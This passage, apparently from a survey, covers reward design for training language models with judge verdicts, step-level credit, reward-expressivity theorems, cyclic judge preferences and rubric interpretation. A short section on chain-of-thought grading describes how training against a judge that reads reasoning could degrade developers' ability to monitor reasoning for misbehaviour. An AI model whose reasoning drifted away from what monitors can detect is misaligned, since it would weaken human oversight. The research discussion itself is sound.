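A developer can avoid combining comments by asking for one verdict on the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a weighted rubric to do this for agents that repair software. The judge can score one failed repair above another for coming closer to the fault, even though both failed the same tests.

However, one score doesn't show which steps deserve credit or blame. If GRPO gives the three-step run a low advantage, it discourages both finding the right report and sending the wrong dose.

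Judging a long record is also difficult. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested language-model judges and scalar reward models on whole trajectories. On trajectories of up to five turns, the judges were 60.2% accurate and the scalar models 56.8%. On those of more than 30 turns, the figures were 65.8% and 52.0%. The judges' advantage grew from 3.4 to 13.8 percentage points, though the mix of tasks also changed with length.

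Some methods start with an overall result and divide it among the steps. In *DRACO* (2026), a model receives pass-or-fail marks for the trajectory and identifies the steps that caused each one. A step counts as relevant if changing or removing it would have altered the mark. The model must name at least one step even when the fault is an omission, so if the agent never checked the dose, the blame falls on some step it did take. *SkillRubric* (2026) also divides each result among the responsible turns, and adds credit for progress during each turn.

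To produce its initial training data, *ARCO* (2026) has a model read a finished trajectory and its final reward, write criteria for every step and score each criterion from −1 to 1. A step's score is the average across its criteria, and the model is instructed to make the step scores sum exactly to the final reward. This constraint fixes only the total, so it doesn't determine which step was at fault. If a three-step run earned −0.6, scores of 0.2, 0.2 and −1 would satisfy it, but so would −0.2 for every step.

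### Judging an intermediate step

A judge can also evaluate a step as soon as the agent has taken it. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, apply a rubric to one intermediate action. Their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query, then a search system finds documents and another model writes the answer. They train only the model that rewrites the question.

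Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as preserving the meaning of the question and keeping important names. A judge scores each rewritten query 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The reward combines the weighted total of these scores with a measure of how well the next step, the search, worked.

"Dense reward" often means a reward at every step, but here it means a graded reward in place of pass or fail. Pass-or-fail rewards can leave GRPO with nothing to compare. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts all get the same reward with probability

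$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard question with $p = 0.1$ and eight attempts, this is about 43%.

| Training reward | Groups with different rewards | Answer in the top three documents |
|---|---|---|
| None, using the original question | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Grading the search results made many more groups usable, but the trained model's results were no better than those from the unchanged question. Adding the rubric improved the result by about two percentage points. This is some evidence that the experts' criteria contributed more than finer scores alone. Bansal and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions, so their results don't show how well it would work in finance, the field they had in mind, or for an agent that needs a verdict at every step.

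### When the verdict depends on the past

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, but a judge's comment often depends on earlier steps too. Suppose the state is the current draft of the summary, and the action is to send it. The judge writes "Good" if the agent checked the dose earlier and "Reckless" if it didn't. The draft may be identical in both cases, so no function $r(s, a)$ can match both verdicts. If the verdicts score 1 and −1 and are equally common, the best single estimate is 0 whether or not the agent checked the dose, so it would have no reason to check.

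*TRCA* (2026) keeps to the Markov form by judging each transition (a state, an action and the next state). Its rubric rewards actions that reveal useful information or advance the task, and penalises those that the environment can't execute. But a judge limited to one transition can't determine whether the agent checked the dose earlier unless the state records that check.

The general solution is to make the history part of the state:

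$$\tilde{s}_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $o_i$ is what the agent observed after action $a_i$. The earlier check is now part of $\tilde{s}_t$, so the two cases are different states and can have different rewards. Hong and colleagues define the state of their agents in this way.

When the state includes the full history, the agent almost never encounters the same state twice. If each step has ten possible outcomes, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories after 20 steps, so the agent has to generalise from similar ones. Judging also takes more computation. If each step adds 500 tokens, a judge that rereads the history after each of 40 steps processes 410,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for one verdict at the end.

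Sometimes a small part of the history is enough. For safety, the judge in *Aligning Agents via Planning* scores a trajectory by its worst outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5. If three steps scored 5, 5 and 1, the result would be 1. To express this as a sum, the state only has to include the lowest score so far, $m_t$, starting from $m_0 = 5$. The reward at each step is

$$m_t - m_{t-1}$$

which gives 0, 0 and −4. Without discounting, these always add up to the worst score minus 5. Similarly, a note of whether the agent has checked the dose would be enough to separate "Good" from "Reckless". This requires the developer to know in advance which facts the judge will need, whereas a judge who writes freely may mention anything that happened.

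A later event can also change the verdict on an earlier step. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) points out that a user may implicitly evaluate earlier work in their next message, and that an agent may overwrite its own changes. If the agent writes the wrong dose in its second step and corrects it in the fifth, a judge who comments after the second step will call it a serious error. Waiting until the end lets the judge take the correction into account, but the agent then gets no feedback until it has finished.

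## Whether every judgement can be expressed as a number

A written verdict usually contains more information than a score, but that doesn't prove that a reward function can't express the goal behind it. When a teacher in Sumers and colleagues' game wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued", no score for the last round could have replaced the message, yet the teacher's goal was a list of point values. Conversely, a judge who answers only "A" or "B" provides at most one bit of information per comparison, but if the answers form a cycle, no set of scores agrees with them.

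### What the theorem requires

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a reward function can express. They describe a goal as a designer's preferences between histories, which record everything the agent observes and does. Because chance affects what happens, these preferences must also cover lotteries, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, they always prefer the first policy's lottery to the second's.

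They prove that a Markov reward function expresses the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. In the table, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are lotteries, $X \succsim Y$ means that the designer considers $X$ at least as good as $Y$, and $p$ is a probability between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Condition | A verdict that seems to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$, or both | "Each is better in its own way." |
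| Transitivity | If $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$ | A over B, B over C, and C over A |
| Independence | $X \succsim Y$ exactly when $pX + (1-p)Z \succsim pY + (1-p)Z$ | "At most 5% of summaries may give a wrong dose." |
| Continuity | If $X \succsim Y \succsim Z$, some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$ | "No gain in style is worth any chance of a fatal dose." |
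| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same step in front of $X$ and $Y$ multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor | "Use milligrams or micrograms, but not both." |

The first four axioms are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The designer's preferences satisfy them if and only if some utility function $u$ gives every history a number so that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If a language model writes one response and gets one reward, these four axioms are enough, because the utility of the response can serve as $r(x, y)$.

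In longer tasks, the change in utility after each step can serve as the reward, but it may depend on everything that came before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. If $\tau$ is a single step and $h$ is the history that follows it, the utility takes the form

$$u(\tau \cdot h) = r(\tau) + \gamma(\tau)\, u(h)$$

which is a discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Doubling every reward would express the same preference, and so Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as notation whose meaning is the preference it stands for.

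### Incomparable responses

A judge who writes "Each is better in its own way" about summaries A and B may mean that they are equally good, which satisfies completeness, or that neither is better and they aren't equally good, which violates it.

A small improvement to A can show which of these two meanings the judge intended. Suppose someone corrects a typing error in A to produce A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. A judge who still writes "Each is better in its own way" when comparing A+ with B can't have meant that A and B were tied. No scores fit all three verdicts, because they would have to make A equal to B, B equal to A+, and A+ higher than A.

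*TrustJudge* (2025) counts a judge as inconsistent if it calls the first and second responses a tie, and the second and third a tie, but prefers one of the first and third to the other. That is fair if "tie" means equally good, but a judge may also call two responses a tie because it has no other way to report that they are incomparable. A researcher can't distinguish this judge from a careless one from the labels alone, but might be able to from the written verdict.

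In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) regard completeness as a real restriction on what a designer can ask for. They mention happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable, and ask what common currency could measure both a walk on the beach and breakfast. They also cite Ruth Chang's point that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. This suggests that some incomplete verdicts can be resolved by specifying the respect in which to compare. "Which summary is better?" may have no answer, but the answer to "Which is better for a patient who already knows the side effects?" is clearly A, as long as nothing else is missing.

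Choosing response A over response B doesn't mean judging A to be better. People often argue that the model has to write something, so its behaviour will rank the responses anyway, and even the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues has an implied reward. But the model can follow an incomplete judgement without ranking the responses that the judge left unranked. If the judge finds A and B incomparable and C worse than both, a reward of 1 for A and B and 0 for C lets the model write either A or B.

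When a group contains A+, A and B, the model should write A+ or B but never A. A therefore needs a lower reward than B, although the two had equal rewards before. A fixed function $r(x, y)$ can't meet both requirements. A reward that depends on the rest of the group can, for example by giving 1 to every response that no other response in the group clearly beats. GRPO already compares responses in groups, so such a rule would be easy to use, but it isn't a reward function in the sense of the theorem.

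### A cycle among three summaries

Suppose the judge ranks the three trial summaries on each criterion.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Readability | C | A | B |

These rankings fit the original verdicts, since C has the wrong figure, A omits the side effects and B is the hardest to read. A judge who follows the majority of the criteria therefore prefers A to B (on accuracy and readability), B to C (on accuracy and completeness) and C to A (on completeness and readability).

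Each summary wins one of its two comparisons, so its win rate is 1/2. If the win rates serve as rewards, every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though the judge made nine definite judgements.

A weighted sum produces a ranking. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, and the rubric weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 for accuracy, completeness and readability, A gets 2.3 points, B gets 2.4 and C gets 1.3. The advantages are 0.60, 0.81 and −1.41. Training therefore favours B slightly over A, and the rewards don't show that A beats B on two of the three criteria.

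The sum may still be the better rule, even though it hides the cycle. Counting criteria gives readability the same weight as accuracy, which is the only reason the cycle arises. If the designer cares about the criteria in the ratio 1.0 to 0.7 to 0.3, a single number can express their goal. The cycle is a serious problem for the reward hypothesis only if the designer has no such weights, or would still prefer C to A after thinking about how much each criterion matters.

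Cycles of this kind are easy to find in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) searches for them in language models' results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. It treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which of two models is better, and concludes that cyclic preferences are widespread when accuracy and efficiency both count. However, it counts a subject as cyclic if any three measures produce a cycle among any three models, so the result is stronger evidence that cycles can be found than that a typical comparison would contain one.

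### How often judges produce cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured cycles in the verdicts of two OpenAI models. For each instruction in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, the judge compared the answers of three models in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 20.9% and 22.9% whichever models it compared. A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance by this measure.

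Much of the intransitivity came from position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed with the order of the answers. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Giving the judge a checklist reduced intransitivity slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased intransitivity. Allowing ties also increased intransitivity, which fits the suspicion that judges use "tie" for more than one kind of verdict.

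In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries that eight systems wrote of 30 documents. The largest open judge had about 70 billion parameters. The eight summaries of each document made 56 sets of three. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of these sets formed a cycle, depending on the judge, in which A was preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. But between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, one judge produced a cycle on 67% of documents. The judges were asked about one criterion at a time, which rules out conflicts between criteria as the obvious cause.

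The share of documents with a cycle partly reflects how many sets each document has. If cycles occurred at random in 0.8% of sets, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found for the judge with that rate. For the judge with a rate of 4.1%, random cycles would have affected about 90% of documents, but only 50% had any, and in the worst document 30% of the sets were cyclic. This judge's cycles cluster in a few documents, mostly those whose summaries differ only slightly in quality.

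Some judges produce cycles much more often than others. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. None of these studies covers the strongest current models, which may produce fewer cycles.

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B compare responses to 100 prompts, once with a whole checklist and once with each item separately. Judging the items separately produced fewer cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. But with enough responses to compare, both methods often produced them.

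### Are the cycles just mistakes?

Bowling and colleagues write that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". They respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a person's goal from how that person behaves in pursuing it. On this view, a judge whose preferences form a cycle has made at least one mistake, and the developer should correct it before training.

Several systems do this. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) look for cycles and near ties in their preference data, then correct the pairs concerned or give them less weight. They fit the data with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $\theta$ and sets the chance that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

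$$\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Scores can't form a cycle, so a model that assigns them can't represent judgements that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters out cyclic judgements before training. Its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists and that cycles come mainly from random errors, but the paper acknowledges that preferences involving several criteria can be intransitive without any error.

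*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether random errors are a sufficient explanation. In each of four tasks, seven open models compared every pair from a set of 50 items, with four wordings of the question and the items in both orders. The models chose the funnier joke in one task and whom a runaway car should hit in another. In the other two, they chose the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life.

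If a judge has one true ranking and makes independent random errors, and it usually prefers A to B and B to C, then it should prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B or B to C. The models broke this rule far more often than such errors could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

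Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings, which could produce a cycle among the three summaries. A judge who ranks by accuracy, completeness or readability, each a third of the time, will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. If the judge followed one ranking with random errors, the first two probabilities would imply a probability of at least 2/3 for preferring A to C, but here it is 1/3. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences would give all three summaries the same score.

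A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did, which suggests that the cycles are systematic but not that they are correct. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city populations took about three rankings, although only one ranking is right. Cycles about facts are therefore errors, and a developer can reasonably correct them. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no single correct ranking, so removing the cycles may remove one of several defensible opinions.

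### Limits on risk

Independence is the condition that mixing the same alternative into both options shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Limits on how often something may go wrong can violate it. Suppose a hospital requires that at most 5% of a model's summaries give a wrong dose, and among models that meet this limit, it prefers the one whose summaries more patients understand. Model S never gets the dose wrong, and 50% of patients understand its summaries. Model R gets the dose wrong 10% of the time, but 90% of patients understand its summaries. The hospital chooses S.

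Now suppose half of the patients get a printed leaflet, which is always correct and which 60% understand. If the other half get summaries from R, the overall error rate is 5%, which is within the limit, and 75% of all patients understand what they read. If they get summaries from S, only 55% of all patients understand. The hospital now chooses R, although the leaflet is the same in both cases.

A reward function would assign a fixed penalty to each wrong dose. A penalty large enough to favour S in the first case also favours S in the second. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in a small decision process where the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above zero.

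The example also shows why many people accept independence. Patients who get their summaries from R still face a 10% chance of a wrong dose, and the leaflets given to other people don't help them. The hospital's limit makes sense as a rule about totals, but it is a poor guide to what each patient should receive. Other departures from independence are harder to dismiss. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the Allais paradox, in which people violate independence when choosing between gambles because they value certainty. They conclude that the axiom excludes goals that are sensitive to risk.

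Continuity requires a break-even point between a certain dull summary and a gamble on a perfect or dangerous one. In the earlier comparison between an erratic model and a dull one, a perfect summary scored 1, a dull one 0.7 and a dangerous one −5. With those scores, a dull summary is worth the same as a gamble with a 5% chance of danger, because 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.7. If a dangerous summary scores −299 instead, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%. Under any finite penalty, some chance of danger is still acceptable, so no reward can express "No gain in style is worth any chance of a fatal dose." Taken literally, though, that judgement would forbid using a model at all if a dull text from another source carried less risk. The judge probably means that the penalty should be very large, and a number can express that.

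### When a step depends on an earlier one

Suppose a summary gives two doses, and the judge's standard is "Use milligrams or micrograms, but not both." Let $X$ be writing the second dose in milligrams and $Y$ writing it in micrograms. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference says that for any first step $\tau$,

$$u(\tau \cdot X) - u(\tau \cdot Y) = \gamma(\tau)\left(u(X) - u(Y)\right)$$

with $\gamma(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. If the first dose was in milligrams, $X$ is better, so the left side is positive and $u(X)$ must be greater than $u(Y)$. If the first dose was in micrograms, the left side is negative and $u(X)$ must be less than $u(Y)$. Both can't be true, so the standard breaks the axiom.

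Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approach the same limitation from a different direction. Their designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then looks for a Markov reward that makes all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. Here, the two policies that keep to one unit are acceptable. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for the first and second doses, and $m$ and $\mu$ the two units. Whatever the rewards are,

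$$\left[r_1(m) + \gamma r_2(m)\right] + \left[r_1(\mu) + \gamma r_2(\mu)\right] = \left[r_1(m) + \gamma r_2(\mu)\right] + \left[r_1(\mu) + \gamma r_2(m)\right]$$

The left side is the sum of the two consistent policies' returns, and the right side is the sum for the two policies that mix units. The consistent policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both of the others. Abel and colleagues give two similar examples. In one, the agent has to choose a different action in each of two states. In the other, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but can choose which.

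Sets of acceptable policies that no reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and almost always found some. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were harder to express. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

Rewards fail to capture some of their examples for another reason. If two policies differ only in a situation that never arises, they always earn the same return. A judge makes this kind of distinction by writing "It got the dose right, but it would have invented one if the report had left it out." Rewards can capture it only if training includes reports that leave out the dose. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by considering only goals about what actually happens.

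Adding the first unit to the state solves the problem, just as adding a note of the earlier dose check did for the verdicts "Good" and "Reckless". The problem doesn't arise if the judge reads the finished summary as one response. The failure of the fifth axiom therefore matters for rewards on single steps, but much less for a verdict on the whole response.

### Asking for variety

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that use only allowed actions, given some fixed list of allowed actions for each state. Any mixture of optimal policies is therefore also optimal. This means no Markov reward can make the optimal policies exactly those that always go in the same direction, because a policy that goes left in some states and right in others would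 be optimal too.

The condition also excludes goals that require randomness. No Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock. People can easily express such a goal in a written judgement. Someone who reads a hundred of a model's letters of condolence might write, "Each one is fine, but they all open with the same sentence." If a reward scores each letter separately and several openings are optimal, using the same one every time is also optimal.

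In practice, language models are trained with the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and this changes the result. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

which leaves some probability for every letter that the original model could have written. The variety comes from the original model and the penalty, however, and not from the reader's complaint. To act on the complaint itself, a developer would have to judge letters in batches, and treat the whole batch as the response.

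### Using several numbers

If one number isn't enough, a reward can have several. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a multidimensional Markov reward can characterise any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

Two numbers are enough for the example with two doses. The first reward is +1 for milligrams in the first dose, −1 for milligrams in the second, and 0 for micrograms in either. The second reward reverses the signs. A policy counts as acceptable if neither undiscounted total is below 0.

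| Units | First total | Second total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milligrams, then milligrams | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Micrograms, then micrograms | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Milligrams, then micrograms | 1 | −1 | No |
| Micrograms, then milligrams | −1 | 1 | No |

A list of rubric marks is a vector reward until someone adds the marks up. For accuracy, side effects and readability, summary A earns (1, 0, 1), B earns (1, 1, 0) and C earns (0, 1, 1). The vectors preserve the incomparability of the summaries, since none is at least as good as another on every criterion, but for the same reason they don't determine which summary the model should write. The designer still needs weights, minimum levels or an order of priority. Bowling and colleagues point out that gaining this extra expressive power means violating at least one of the axioms.

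### A mixture that no rival beats

A model can also respond to a cycle by varying what it writes. The von Neumann winner is the policy with the best chance of being preferred against its toughest rival:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For the three summaries under majority judgement, this policy writes each with probability 1/3. Against a rival that always writes A, it draws when it writes A, loses when it writes B and wins when it writes C, so its average score is 1/2. It also averages 1/2 against a rival that always writes B or one that always writes C. But a policy that always writes A loses every time to one that always writes C.

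The probabilities needn't be equal. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. The winning policy then writes A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Against a rival that always writes A, its chance of winning is 1/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.1 + 4/7 × 0.7 = 0.5, and it has the same chance against a rival that always writes B or one that always writes C. A winning policy always exists, even if the verdicts aren't transitive.

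However, a policy that no rival beats overall may still do badly on a particular criterion. On accuracy alone, A beats both of the other summaries, so the equal mixture has only a 1/6 chance of beating A. No other mixture can guarantee a better chance against every rival on every criterion, because every mixture gives at least one summary a probability of 1/3 or less. If a rival always writes that summary, the mixture has at most a 1/6 chance of beating it on the criterion where that summary ranks first.

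Zhang, Yu and colleagues deal with this by keeping the rival close to a reference model. Their policy solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{k} \min_{\pi'} \left[ P_k(\pi \succ \pi') + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) \right]$$

for each prompt, where $P_k$ is the chance of winning on criterion $k$. A rival that drifts far from the reference model increases the second term, so it can no longer choose the most awkward response every time. The best rival has a simple formula, which means that the developers have to train only one model. At each update, their algorithm, PROSPER, finds the criterion on which the model currently does worst and improves the model on that.

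They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with checklists and compared PROSPER with a weighted sum of the checklist scores.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 |
| Weighted sum | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| PROSPER with one judgement for the whole checklist | 44.2 | 55.3 |
| PROSPER with separate criteria | 49.2 | 55.4 |

Keeping the criteria separate helped on Arena-Hard but made no real difference on AlpacaEval. The weighted-sum method also scores responses individually, while PROSPER compares them in pairs, so how the criteria are combined may not account for the whole gain.

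PROSPER still calculates a number for each response to update the model. The number depends on the rival responses and on the criterion where the model is weakest at the time, so the same response can get a high value early in training and a low one later. A fixed reward function would give it the same value throughout.

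## How the reader of the text fixes the reward

A rubric can stay the same throughout training and still not fully determine the reward. A reward function has to return a number for every response that training produces, including responses nobody anticipated. The instruction "Be helpful to the patient" rules out a summary of the wrong trial, but it doesn't determine whether a short summary is more helpful than a thorough one. The judge has to decide that, so the reward used to train the model depends on both the rubric and the judge.

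Let $\rho$ be the written text and $J$ the judge who applies it. With the reading rule $h$, the expected reward is

$$r_{\rho, J}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim J(\cdot \mid \rho, x, y)}\left[h(x, y, v)\right]$$

Two judges with the same rubric are therefore two reward functions wherever their verdicts differ. Suppose two more trial summaries are both accurate and complete. Summary F uses everyday words but runs to 900 words, while summary G takes 150 words and uses terms such as "hypotension". One judge thinks "readable" requires everyday words, and the other thinks it requires brevity. With the earlier weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 for accuracy, side effects and readability, the rewards are:

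| Summary | Judge who wants everyday words | Judge who wants brevity |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| G | 0.85 | 1.00 |

In a group of just these two summaries, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1. The two judges would therefore train the model in opposite directions, even though they disagree only about the criterion with the smallest weight. Averaging their scores gives both summaries 0.925, so the model learns nothing from them.

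A more precise text could remove disagreement between readers, but a program can usually check a criterion that leaves nothing to interpret. The qualities that still need a judge are the ones readers can disagree about.

### Numbers need interpreting too

Numerical rewards need interpreting, just as verbal ones do. For Abel and Ho, who treat rewards as notation for preferences, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Another of their examples is the reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4. Without discounting, its total is higher than that of 3, 0, 0, 0 (5 against 3), but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is lower (2 against 3). Ranking the sequences therefore requires choosing a rule for combining their rewards.

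Once the designer has chosen the reward function and the discount factor, everyone who does the arithmetic correctly will rank policies the same way. No calculation settles which policy better follows the instruction "Be helpful to the patient", and two careful readers can disagree without either making a mistake.

Measuring what a reward is for also requires interpretation. The soda-can robot earns 1 for each can, and its sensor determines whether a crushed can counts. The designer may never have considered crushed cans, so the sensor settles a question the designer left open, much as a judge does. But the sensor's threshold can stay the same throughout training, whereas a language model may interpret "readable" differently from one run to the next.

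### What the judge sees

The material given to the judge is part of the specification too. Suppose the judge reads each summary without the trial report. It can't check the figures, so it accepts any plausible number. Summary C, which has a wrong figure but is complete and easy to read, now appears to meet all three criteria. Its reward rises from 0.50 to 1.00, ahead of B at 0.85 and A at 0.65. Training then favours the inaccurate summary, although the rubric still lists accuracy as essential.

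Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the judge sees only the answer, two responses with the same answer earn the same expected reward, however different their reasoning. If the judge also sees the reasoning, it can penalise a lucky guess, but training then favours reasoning that the judge rates highly. This is a problem for developers who check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

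If automated graders accidentally score a model's chain of thought, the reward changes even if the criteria stay the same. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses how this happened at OpenAI during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI investigated the consequences, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis.

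### Vague and open-textured words

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings. For example, "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary, like "tall", since there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

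"Readable" is both ambiguous and vague. The judges of F and G disagree about what it means, and a definition such as "short enough for a patient to finish" would settle that disagreement. The definition would still be vague, because patients differ in how much they will read. A limit of 200 words would remove the vagueness, but a 200-word summary would then pass and a 201-word summary would fail.

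Philosophers call a term open-textured if, however carefully it is defined, unforeseen cases can leave it unclear whether the term applies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention the legal question of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" in a park that bans vehicles. Similarly, if a rubric asks for "every side effect" of a drug, it may be unclear whether headaches count when they were just as common among patients who took a placebo.

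This openness also makes words useful. Suppose a footnote in the trial report mentions that the manufacturer has withdrawn the drug. A program that checks a fixed list of facts would ignore the footnote, but a judge applying "Be helpful to the patient" would probably object to a summary that left it out. The instruction covers a case its author never considered, but only because the judge can work out what the instruction implies.

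*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, however long, there is some true reward function that the criteria don't predict at all. That function may be one nobody cares about. For example, a rubric for medical accuracy doesn't need to predict how well a summary rhymes. The proof is more relevant to a developer who uses one rubric for many different tasks.

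*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from law. One gives the judge instructions modelled on the principles courts use to interpret statutes. The other repeatedly rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous. The paper reports initial promise for both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating every disagreement as a fault to remove. They cite an experiment in which a panel of judge models disagreed about what counted as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. Reasonable people disagree about that too, so making the models agree would hide a moral choice without justifying it. Training still needs a reward for each response, so someone has to make that choice, and the objection is most persuasive as an argument for making it openly. In one content-moderation system they describe, a model applies several paraphrases of the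 same policy, and if the verdicts conflict, the case goes to the people who write the policy.

### Testing whether verdicts are stable

If the text alone fixed the reward, a verdict would stay the same in three situations:

- the same judge reads the same material again;
- someone rewords the text without changing its meaning;
- a different judge model takes over.

Paraphrases would then count as one specification, much as Xu and colleagues' theory groups hypotheses that the verifier can't tell apart. Verdicts should also change when the meaning changes, because a judge who marks every criterion as met would pass all three tests.

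Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested a related kind of stability by altering the prompts and responses that reward models score. For each pair of a better and a worse response, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the two scores into the reward model's confidence in the better one, then checked whether this confidence fell after each change. The table shows the results for 26 reward models on ordinary chat.

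| Change | Models with a significant loss of confidence |
|---|---|
| Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 |
| An irrelevant web link after the prompt | 13 |
| Synonyms in the responses | 20 |
| Responses translated into another language | 22 |

The reward models were much more robust in mathematics and coding than in chat and safety. Zang and colleagues used ten of them to train language models with and without such changes in the training data. The more confidence a reward model had lost, the worse the language model trained with the changes did against the one trained without them (rank correlation −0.88).

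Only three of the 26 models were generative reward models. Confidence fell in all three after translation and in two after the use of synonyms, so a judge that generates text can still be affected by these changes. Some of the losses may be justified, because Zang and colleagues say that synonyms and translation alter the semantic core, although they also describe the altered responses as semantically equivalent.

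Rewording the judge's instructions is a more direct test of whether the text fixes the reward. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge answered twice with each wording, which separates the effect of wording from ordinary noise. If a judge gives the same answer 95% of the time on identical instructions and 85% of the time across the two wordings, rewording lowers its consistency by 10 percentage points.

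This subtraction can make an inconsistent judge look stable. A judge that gives the same verdict only 60% of the time on identical instructions might do so 58% of the time when the wording changes, so rewording appears to lower agreement by only two points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference if agreement on identical instructions is below 90%.

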